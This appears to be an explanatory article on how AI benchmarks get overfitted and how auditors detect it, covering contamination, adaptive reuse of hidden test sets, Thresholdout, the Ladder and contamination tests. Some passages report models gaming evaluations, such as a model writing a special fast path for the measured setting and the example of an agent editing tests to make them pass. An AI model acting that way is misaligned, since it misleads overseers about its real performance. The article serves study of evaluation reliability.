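# Auditing AI benchmarks against overfitting

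## What does it mean to overfit a benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or errands done with software tools. One benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Technology executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmark scores to be fundamental to deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the EU AI Act.

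Developers build a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit a set of examples, called the training set. A good fit on those examples proves little, because a model that had only memorized them would fit just as well. Researchers therefore score the model on separate examples, called the test set. Hardt writes that statistical theory prescribed locking the test set in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to use. A held-out set is a test set that developers cannot see or train on. Whether a test set is public or held out matters more now, because language models train on huge crawls of the web and outsiders rarely know what those crawls contained.

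Benchmark overfitting is a rise in benchmark score that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. One cause is memorising the test items, as a student might memorise last year's exam paper, but there are others.

### Four routes to an inflated score

The crudest way to overfit a benchmark is contamination, in which test questions, answers or close variants end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a few solved problems from the programming benchmark HumanEval and one more to solve, then let it keep writing after it had answered. The model wrote out the next four problems of the test in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling from the original ("examble"). In repeated runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Contamination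 can give even a weak model high scores. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on public test material, and it got strong leaderboard scores.

A held-out set prevents contamination only while it stays out of training data, which is hard to ensure. Paraphrased test questions get past filters that search for matching text, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out, and so do near-duplicates. Hiding tests from a model during evaluation also doesn't guarantee that they were kept out of its training data. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, does not show the model its grading tests. Yet *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions for a harmony exercise, included four vocal ranges that the grading tests check but the instructions never mention. Vocal ranges are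 textbook knowledge, so a single case like this could be a good guess.

Adaptive overfitting comes from choosing models by their scores on the same test set, and it can happen even if no questions leak. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would get 75% of all possible questions right, and scores them on the same 500 hidden questions. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 3.6 points too high on average, and the developer will publish that version. Google researchers describe the same problem in competitions. Once a team changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model depends on the held-out data, and the public score can keep rising while true performance stays the same. A hidden test set therefore prevents adaptive overfitting if the developer gets only one score from it. With repeated use, it only slows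 the overfitting, at a rate that depends on the test set's size and how much feedback it returns.

The extent of adaptive overfitting in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of a substantial effect. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found a good deal of overfitting when three language models wrote programs for graphics chips, in a loop that kept a new program only if it scored higher than the last. Of 53 programs that got faster in the measured settings, 16 (30%) failed to carry the gain to a held-out setting, which the loop never measured. One of them, by Claude Opus 4.7, ran about eight times as fast as the starting program in the measured settings but slower than it in the held-out one, because the model had written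 a special fast path for the measured case. Two of the 16 failures occurred because the hardware was already at its limit, not because of overfitting. The results probably differ from Kaggle's because these programs could detect which setting they were running in and change their behaviour accordingly.

Gallego mistakenly disclosed the held-out setting in three of the task descriptions, and some models wrote code for that setting. In a rerun of one of these tasks, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the starting speed on the held-out setting with the disclosure, and at 0.68 times after Gallego removed it.

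A developer can also train for a test's format or task type without using any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models. They found that models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, such as multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each test.

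A further experiment on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Newer models had no clear lead on the usual form of these benchmarks, which scores the completion a model gives the highest probability. They led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, so the newer models had got better at multiple choice.

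A hidden test set cannot detect gains from training on a benchmark's question format, since its questions have the same format as the public ones. Whether such a gain counts as overfitting depends on what "the same kind" of task means. If it means other multiple-choice questions, the gain is real, because it carries over to new ones. If the benchmark is supposed to compare how much models know, much of the gain is spurious. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and do not call it cheating. They would rather give every model the same preparation than try to forbid it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends making that a default step.

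Exploiting the grader means getting points from the scoring procedure without doing the task. A programming agent told to make a set of tests pass might edit the tests. If a second AI model marks the answers, an answer might score higher because of its style. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking a judge model for an overall verdict partly because the judge may score a wordy answer differently from a terse correct one. On benchmarks that reward honest confidence, a model can learn the scoring rule instead of learning when it is likely to be right. Hidden questions mostly fail to block these exploits, because the same flawed grader marks the answers. They help only where the exploit depends on knowing exactly what the grader will check.

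### Estimating the gap

The usual way to look for overfitting is to score a model on two sets of questions, one public and one held out, and subtract. Some difference will appear by luck even for an honest model, so the auditor needs a margin of error. If the model gets a share p₁ of n₁ public questions right and a share p₂ of n₂ held-out questions, the 95% margin on the gap is roughly

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

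If each set has 500 questions and the scores are 85% and 75%, the two terms are 0.1275/500 and 0.1875/500. Their sum is 0.00063, and its square root is 0.025. The margin is therefore about 5 points, and the true gap plausibly lies between 5 and 15. With 100 questions in each set, the margin grows to about 11 points. The same 10-point gap is then compatible with anything from slightly below zero to 21, so it is weak evidence of overfitting. Small gaps take many more questions to establish. For scores near 80%, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,400 questions in each set. An auditor who checks twenty models that have not overfit should also expect about one to fall outside the 95% margin by chance.

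MCP-Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools, is close to the 500-question example. Bandi and colleagues randomly split 1,000 tasks into public and private halves and tested 20 models on both. The gaps between public and private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. For a model scoring around 70%, the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so the largest gaps are hard to attribute to chance, but many of the others are not. All the models were tested on the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be easier, every gap would be larger. The differences between developers are more interesting, with OpenAI's models averaging +8.4 points and open-source models +3.8, but these could also arise if the public half had more tasks that suit one family of models. Bandi and colleagues treat the pattern as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination, which seems right.

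The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard, which has misled careful people. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, then the leading image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They divided such a drop into three parts: inflation from years of tuning against the old test, any difference in difficulty between the two sets, and sampling luck. With 10,000 new images, luck could account for only about a point.

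To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared many models. If tuning against the old test had caused the drop, later models, which had been tuned more, should have lost more. Instead, each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models barely changed. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a statistical bias in how the new set had been matched to the old. Correcting it left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, so most of the drop was not due to overfitting.

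The cleanest protection is to write one pool of questions and split it at random, as Bandi and colleagues did. Altered versions of old questions are harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 89 programming tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when their requirements or starting code changed, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

A near-zero gap between public and private scores is evidence against only some kinds of overfitting. *GIM* (2026) found that public and private questions gave almost identical estimates of ability for 47 model configurations, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is good evidence that none of them had gained from exposure to the public questions. It is not evidence against training for the task type or most exploits of the grader, because those raise both scores together.

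### Saturation and tests of the wrong thing

People often confuse overfitting with saturation, in which the best models score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation can be good news. The best methods now reach about 99.87% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the benchmark as essentially solved. Overfitting can happen far below the ceiling. For example, a model has overfitted a benchmark if its score rises from 40% to 50% because of leaked questions.

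*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The count depends on a judgement about how to calculate the margins. The paper used a formula like the one above but replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. This widens the margins and makes leading models look more alike. The paper also found that private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, but its sample had only four private benchmarks. A private test can also saturate without its questions leaking, if every good model is able to pass it.

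A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. It has construct validity if its score reflects the ability its users have in mind. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU by the most likely completion instead of multiple choice, the newer models' lead almost vanished, which suggests that the standard version mixes knowledge with skill at multiple choice. More hidden questions of the same type would not have exposed this. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* separates three properties of a benchmark that can fail independently: its ranking of models, the level of the scores, and construct validity. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, scores dropped but the ranking held. A reliable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but much less useful to a regulator who needs to know whether a system is fit to deploy.

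### When an audit can act

Before a benchmark's release, an auditor can check the questions and the grader, and make sure some of the questions stay secret. For MCP-Atlas, experts carried out a reference solution to each task, and a second reviewer looked for prompts that gave away tool names. A random public–private split is easy to make only at this stage. Recht and colleagues knew of no such split for ImageNet and had to reconstruct the test years later. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend that designers decide in advance when to revise or retire the benchmark.

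During scoring, the organiser controls how many attempts each developer gets and how much feedback they receive. The organiser can also give every model the same task training before scoring it, or check an agent's record of its work for signs that it tried to exploit the grader.

After publication, an auditor can look for traces of test questions in a model, run it on fresh questions, or recompute its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recomputed the scores of four models, counting each question a model had reproduced from memory as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. This correction removes credit for some questions the model could surely have solved unaided, but it leaves full credit for any leaked question the model did not recite.

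## How often can a hidden test set be reused before its scores mislead?

How often a hidden test set can be reused depends mostly on what developers do with the scores. A hidden set of 10,000 questions can measure thousands of models to within a few points if nobody uses one model's score to design the next. But a developer who sets out to exploit the scores can inflate a model's score by about ten points with a thousand submissions, without seeing any of the questions. Most developers seem to be much closer to not using the scores this way. The evidence comes mainly from benchmarks that report a single number, and it may not apply to benchmarks that report many, or to AI agents that test changes automatically.

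Statisticians call this subject adaptive data analysis, the study of what one can still conclude from a dataset when earlier results on it have influenced later analyses.

### Models that don't depend on the test

Suppose that k models already exist when an organiser draws n test questions at random. Each model has a true score, the share of all possible questions of this kind that it would get right. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its true value. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply it to leaderboards. The chance that at least one of the k test scores is off by more than ε is at most

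2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The factor k is there because every model has its own chance of a lucky or unlucky draw, and the bound adds these chances. Setting the expression to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √( ln(40k) / 2n ). With 10,000 questions, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. The margin grows slowly with the number of models because k appears only inside a logarithm.

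All of this assumes that developers finished the models before scoring any of them on the test set, so the inequality doesn't cover a model that a developer has changed in response to a score.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt show how misleading scores can become when a hidden test set is reused, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. One example is a hidden test of 10,000 yes/no questions.

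1. The attacker fills in 1,000 answer sheets by flipping coins, submits them all and notes the scores.
2. The attacker reverses every sheet that scored below 50%, turning each yes into a no and each no into a yes. All 1,000 sheets now score at least 50%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer across the 1,000 sheets, and submits the result as a new sheet.

The scores of coin-flip sheets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so on average they land 0.4 points away from 50%. After the reversals, the average sheet is right 50.4% of the time, and about 504 of the 1,000 votes on any one question are correct. That number varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 16. The expected count is therefore only a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 votes, above half, but this makes the majority right on about 60% of the questions. On new questions, the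 combined sheet's answers are still coin flips, so it scores 50% on average.

Blum and Hardt's version throws away the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about 500 votes, and the result is about 57%.

When the inflation is small, it is roughly a third of √(k/n). The table compares the inflation with the Hoeffding margin for 10,000 yes/no questions, both in percentage points.

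| Earlier submissions | Margin for independent models | Inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 29 |

Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to break the bound. Reporting coarser scores gives limited protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even when the reported scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is one point here. Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

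Repeated submissions can inflate scores less when each question has more possible answers. Feldman et al. (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that with k submissions, n questions and m possible answers per question, the worst-case inflation falls from the order of √(k/n) to the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 submissions, 10,000 questions and 100 possible answers, both terms are 0.01, compared with 0.1 for yes/no questions.

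### Thresholdout: compare two scores and add noise

One way to protect a test set is to limit what developers learn from it. If a developer has received at most b bits of feedback, that feedback can have led to at most 2ᵇ different models, and Hoeffding's inequality can be used to bound the error in all their scores at once. After 100 yes/no answers about a 10,000-question test, the margin of error for the next model is about 6 points. A full score on that test carries up to about 13 bits, so after 1,000 full scores the same method gives no useful guarantee.

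In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use this argument for one of their methods. Their better-known method, Thresholdout, protects the test set with random noise.

1. The organiser sets a tolerance T, such as 4 points, and a budget B, the number of times the hidden set may reveal overfitting.
2. For each model that a developer submits, the organiser computes its score on the training data and its score on the hidden set.
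3. If the two scores differ by no more than T plus a small random amount, the organiser returns the training score. The developer learns only that the hidden score is close to it.
4. If they differ by more, the organiser returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser stops answering.

T is a gap between two scores, not a probability of being correct like the confidence threshold on a benchmark that rewards abstention. The noise limits how much any single hidden question can influence an answer. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members.

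One test of Thresholdout used data with nothing to learn: 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could truly do better than 50% on such data, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst had to access the held-out set through Thresholdout, with the tolerance T set to 4 points, the overfitting disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the gap between the training and held-out scores is within the tolerance. In a second experiment, where 20 of the features carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

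The theorem guarantees, with a high probability chosen in advance, that every answer is within a chosen error τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that T is set to three quarters of τ. The number of models can grow exponentially with the size of the test if few of them overfit. But to guarantee 1,000 answers to within 5 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, the theorem requires nearly 70 million held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,100 for 1,000 independent models. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran their experiment with much less noise. For tests of realistic size, the evidence for Thresholdout therefore comes more from experiments like theirs than from the theorem.

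A language model also has no obvious training score, since most of its training data isn't test questions. The proof allows any first estimate instead, so an organiser could use the model's score on the public half of the benchmark. But if the public questions had leaked, many models would exceed the tolerance, and the budget would soon run out.

### The Ladder: publish only clear improvements

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's defence, keeps an accurate record of only the best score so far, which is easier than estimating every model's score.

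The organiser chooses a step size η. When a developer submits a model, the organiser compares its hidden score with the best published one. If the new score is higher by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the developer sees the old best score. Suppose the step is one point and the leaderboard stands at 75. A model that scores 75.8 leaves it at 75, while a model that scores 76.4 moves it to 76. The leaderboard can change only about 100 times between 0 and 100, however many models developers submit.

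This gives the majority-vote attack little information to work with. Among 1,000 coin-flip sheets, only seven or eight would be expected to beat all the earlier ones, even if no margin were required. The attacker learns nothing about the others, and a vote of eight sheets gains very little.

The Ladder guarantees that the error on the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions, k, again appears only inside a logarithm, as it does for independent models, but the cube root makes the error shrink more slowly as the number of questions, n, grows. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of (log k/n)^(1/2). For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, their inequality gives a bound of about 16 points at the best choice of step. That is more than the attack gains on an unprotected leaderboard, so the bound offers little practical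 assurance at this size. The simulations are more encouraging, because in a test with 4,000 labels even an attack adapted to the Ladder produced no more error than luck would produce among the same number of random submissions.

Choosing a step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the results. The step size is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new model's results and the best previous model's, divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. If the two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 questions, the new one must score about 0.3 points higher. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it doesn't account for adaptivity or the number of attempts. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the rankings barely changed.

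The Ladder withholds information that developers want. A team that makes a real improvement of half a step sees no change in its score, and a team whose model falls short of the record doesn't learn by how much. An entrant can also get more feedback than intended by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a new attack that works better on the earlier leaderboard methods than on an improved, noisier version of the Ladder.

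### What happens in practice

The evidence from real competitions, where developers are not trying to extract the answers with coin flips, is much more reassuring. During a Kaggle competition, entrants see their scores on the public part of the hidden test, and the final ranking uses the remaining, private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covered 120 competitions, some with as many as 35,000 submissions, and found that improvements on the public part nearly always came with similar improvements on the private part. Signs of overfitting were more common among the top tenth of submissions, but the effects were usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

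Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy were exceptions, with noticeably larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the test set at random. Three had a public or private set of about 200 examples or fewer, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* does not count the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions to these competitions. It suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

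It also questions whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. The Kaggle data can't settle that, because Kaggle already restricts how often entrants may submit. The results show only that restricted reuse of large test sets does little harm.

Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analysed his own entry in a Kaggle contest with a small test set of 103 public images and 206 private ones. Late in the contest he tried 20 small corrections, most of which changed the public score by less than the noise. Only 9 of the 20 moved the private score in the same direction as the public score, about as many as chance would produce.

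The other reassuring evidence comes from rebuilt test sets. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and the ranking of models held on both. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that on CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped less for better models, so the best way to do well on the new test was apparently to keep improving on the old one.

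One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who act on a score only when it clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder algorithm. Feldman and Hardt's result suggests that the larger number of possible answers on image benchmarks probably helps too. Another possible reason is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by luck.

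None of this offers much reassurance about very small hidden sets. ARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles, had a private set of only 100 tasks, and by 2024 entrants had received roughly 10,000 scores on it. Even if all 10,000 entries had been independent of the test, the Hoeffding margin would be about 25 points. The majority-vote attack would not work on ARC, because each answer is a whole grid of colours and random grids are almost never right. The number of scores doesn't show that anyone overfitted, but the margin is far too wide to rule it out.

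### Benchmarks with many scores

Language-model benchmarks often report results on several tasks, and users care about different ones. A company that wants a programming assistant may give most weight to code, which a translation agency may ignore. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study what happens to the Ladder's protection when there are many ways to be the best, depending on how the tasks are weighted.

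A benchmark may have d criteria, such as tasks, and let users put any weights on them. The organiser then has to report the best score so far for whatever weights a user requests. Suppose there are two tasks, and three models arrive in turn. The first gets 10% of the answers wrong on task one and 90% on task two. The second gets 40% wrong on both, and the third gets 90% wrong on task one and 10% on task two. With equal weights, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 40% against 50%. If only task two counts, the third model beats both. Each model sets a record under some weighting when it arrives, so each forces the organiser to reveal something about the hidden set.

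Allouah and Duchi use the term frontier capacity for the largest number of models that can take the lead in turn, each by a fixed margin. This number is small for a single score, because the record can rise by that margin only a limited number of times, but it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria if their weights can be chosen freely.

For a fixed accuracy, confidence and number of criteria, the required test size grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the required size grows in proportion to √k. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Giving an accurate score for every model also requires a test size proportional to √k, so tracking only the best model no longer has an advantage. Allouah and Duchi prove that the required size still grows in proportion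 to √k even if the organiser reveals only which model is approximately the best, and no scores.

They also extend the Ladder to this setting:

1. The organiser keeps a list of published score profiles, each giving one model's result on every criterion.
2. When a new model arrives, the organiser finds the weighting under which it would most improve on the list. Checking only the weighting that a user has just requested would not be enough, because a model that looks useless for task one may be the best so far on task two.
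3. If the improvement exceeds a small margin, after the addition of noise, the organiser adds the new profile to the list, again with noise. The margin is one twentieth of the permitted error, so a quarter of a point if the permitted error is 5 points.
4. The organiser answers users' requests from the list alone.

This Frontier Ladder guarantees that the best score under any requested weighting stays within the permitted error. The required test size grows roughly with the square root of the frontier capacity, so the method is practical for a few criteria but needs a large test set for many. An organiser can reduce the required size by restricting the weights users may request. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the adaptive part of the required size reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. However, this restriction prevents some users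 from making the comparison they need.

Allouah and Duchi tried an attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They picked two real models that tended to fail on different questions and built routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models. They submitted 32,768 routers that chose at random to each benchmark (2,048 for LiveBench), then built a final router by majority vote among those that received favourable feedback. This is close to the attack with coin-flip answer sheets, except that coin flips now determine which model answers each question.

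They compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. They counted the final router as a false winner if it ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

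| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Each figure comes from 250 trials, and the final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any of them. The scalar average of 49% is limited evidence against the Ladder because it covers a very wide range of rates and this version of scalar feedback had no minimum step. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of at least half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback but was still 66.8% with Pareto feedback. A larger margin lowers the rate further but may hide real improvements.

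Allouah and Duchi's attacks involve submitting thousands of random mixtures of two models, which no honest developer does. They say the attacks establish a vulnerability but leave open how often ordinary development runs into it. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains held up on fresh questions. Until someone does that, the good record of Kaggle and ImageNet is only weak evidence about leaderboards that publish ten columns of results.

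### Agents that reuse their own benchmark

Automated improvement loops, in which an AI agent keeps whichever changes score best on a fixed benchmark, are a more ordinary source of heavy reuse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported results on tasks not used to choose the changes.

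Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE for these loops. In each round, the agent submits K candidate changes and learns only which one, if any, the organiser promotes. To judge a candidate, the organiser counts the tasks that only the candidate solves and those that only the current system solves. If the candidate were no better than the current system, it would solve at most half of these tasks on average. The organiser promotes it only if a candidate that was no better would be very unlikely to solve as many.

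How unlikely depends on everything that could have happened so far. If the loop has reached round t and made p promotions, there are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which promotions occurred. REUSE shares out one overall error allowance α among all of these histories. Each comparison gets

α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

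With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance is about 1 in 640 in the first round. By round 100, after three promotions, it is about 4 in 10 quadrillion. If a candidate and the current system disagree on 500 tasks, the candidate has to win by roughly 285 to 215 in the first round and roughly 340 to 160 in round 100. These thresholds give at least a 95% probability that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

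Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one problem, predicting forest cover from map data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000, and checked every promotion on 50,000 examples that no method had used. With 2,000 examples, the simplest method, which promotes whichever candidate gains the most, made 75 false promotions out of about 390. The worst method had a false-promotion rate of 20.7%. REUSE made no false promotions, but it promoted only about three changes per run, compared with 13 for the simplest method.

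The false promotions did little harm. With 2,000 examples, the simplest method gained 7.04 points in total and REUSE gained 7.02. After up to 1,600 candidates, the reused set overstated the simplest method's total gain by only 0.43 points. The benefit of REUSE in this experiment was that each step was more reliable, which matters most to someone who needs to certify individual changes. A standard correction that divides the error allowance equally among all 1,600 comparisons also avoided false promotions, but it gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples. It probably gained less because it is much stricter than REUSE in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available. With 10,000 examples, the standard correction nearly caught up, at 6.90 points against 7.19.

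REUSE's guarantee requires the evaluation set to be independent of the agent's development data and starting system. Limiting feedback cannot restore that independence if the test questions were already in a model's training data.

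## Can an auditor tell whether a model was trained on the test?

An auditor can sometimes prove that a model's training data contained test questions, but can almost never prove that it didn't. The strength of the evidence depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who has the training data can search it, and one who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can check whether they are suspiciously high on the test's text. Outsiders testing a closed commercial model often see only its answers. Even a confirmed leak doesn't show that the score is inflated, because models can forget what they saw early in training.

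### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) follows a protocol that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The protocol flags every test question that shares 13 consecutive words with the training text, then scores the models again without the flagged questions. This method assumes that leaked questions keep their wording and that every flagged question was leaked.

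Matches between a benchmark and training data can also come from a shared source. In the *Lexical Imprint* audit, three benchmarks (BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU) overlapped most with a collection of educational web pages, because the benchmarks and the pages contained the same encyclopedic passages. The answers had not leaked, and removing the flagged questions changed the models' accuracy by no more than the usual variation between training runs.

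Missed leaks are a bigger problem. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Nvidia, describes candidate training data that contained Chinese translations of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Some had been changed to ask for the sum of the original answer's numerator and denominator, so an answer of 3/7 would become 10. These versions share almost no n-grams with the benchmark, but a model trained on them still learns the answer. Nvidia caught them with an AI judge and removed them before training. The judge checks only pairs of texts selected by an earlier search, so it misses any leak that the search misses.

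Leaked test questions can raise a model's score substantially even when they have been reworded. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters matched the scores of far larger ones after training on rephrased or translated test questions.

### The reworded GPQA questions

The developers of Soofi S, a government-funded German-English model, accidentally leaked a benchmark into their training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of their datasets, QA-base, was meant to contain reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the developers published the dataset, outsiders noticed that it also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of expert-level science questions, in English and machine-translated German.

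GPQA has no training questions, but its whole test set is on the Hugging Face website under the default label "train". The Soofi S developers' software selected training data by label, so it included GPQA. The same mistake added three other benchmarks to the training data, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

The leak had not been visible in the scores. During the later phase of training that used QA-base, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data. Scores also rose over the same phase by 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and by 9.0 on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond came from the leak, because finding out would require training the model again without it. Droste and colleagues withdrew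 the GPQA results and recalculated the averages for every model they had compared.

They now also check each dataset against its original publication to make sure that a "training" set really is one, which would have prevented this leak. They screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their benchmarks too, but that check might well have missed the leak because the questions had been reworded.

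### Reading the model's confidence

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. Membership inference uses signals such as these probabilities to judge whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Min-K% averages only those of the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%, or 10 tokens in a 50-token question. If the model has memorised the question, it should assign fairly high probabilities even to unusual names and numbers.

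Min-K% assumes that a model predicts a text well because it was trained on that text. It can therefore wrongly flag a question made of stock phrases and miss a leaked question full of rare names.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes CoDeC, which measures how a model's confidence on a dataset changes when it is shown an example from that dataset.

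1. The auditor records the average log-probability of a question's tokens.
2. The auditor puts another question from the same dataset in front of it and measures again.
3. If the average has fallen, the question counts towards the contamination score.
4. The score is the percentage of questions that count.

The extra example usually raises the model's confidence when the dataset is unfamiliar, because it provides new information about the data. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt recall.

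Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. Given a random pair of datasets, one seen in training and one unseen, CoDeC scores the seen one higher 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 50% for guessing. A hundred questions are enough for a stable score.

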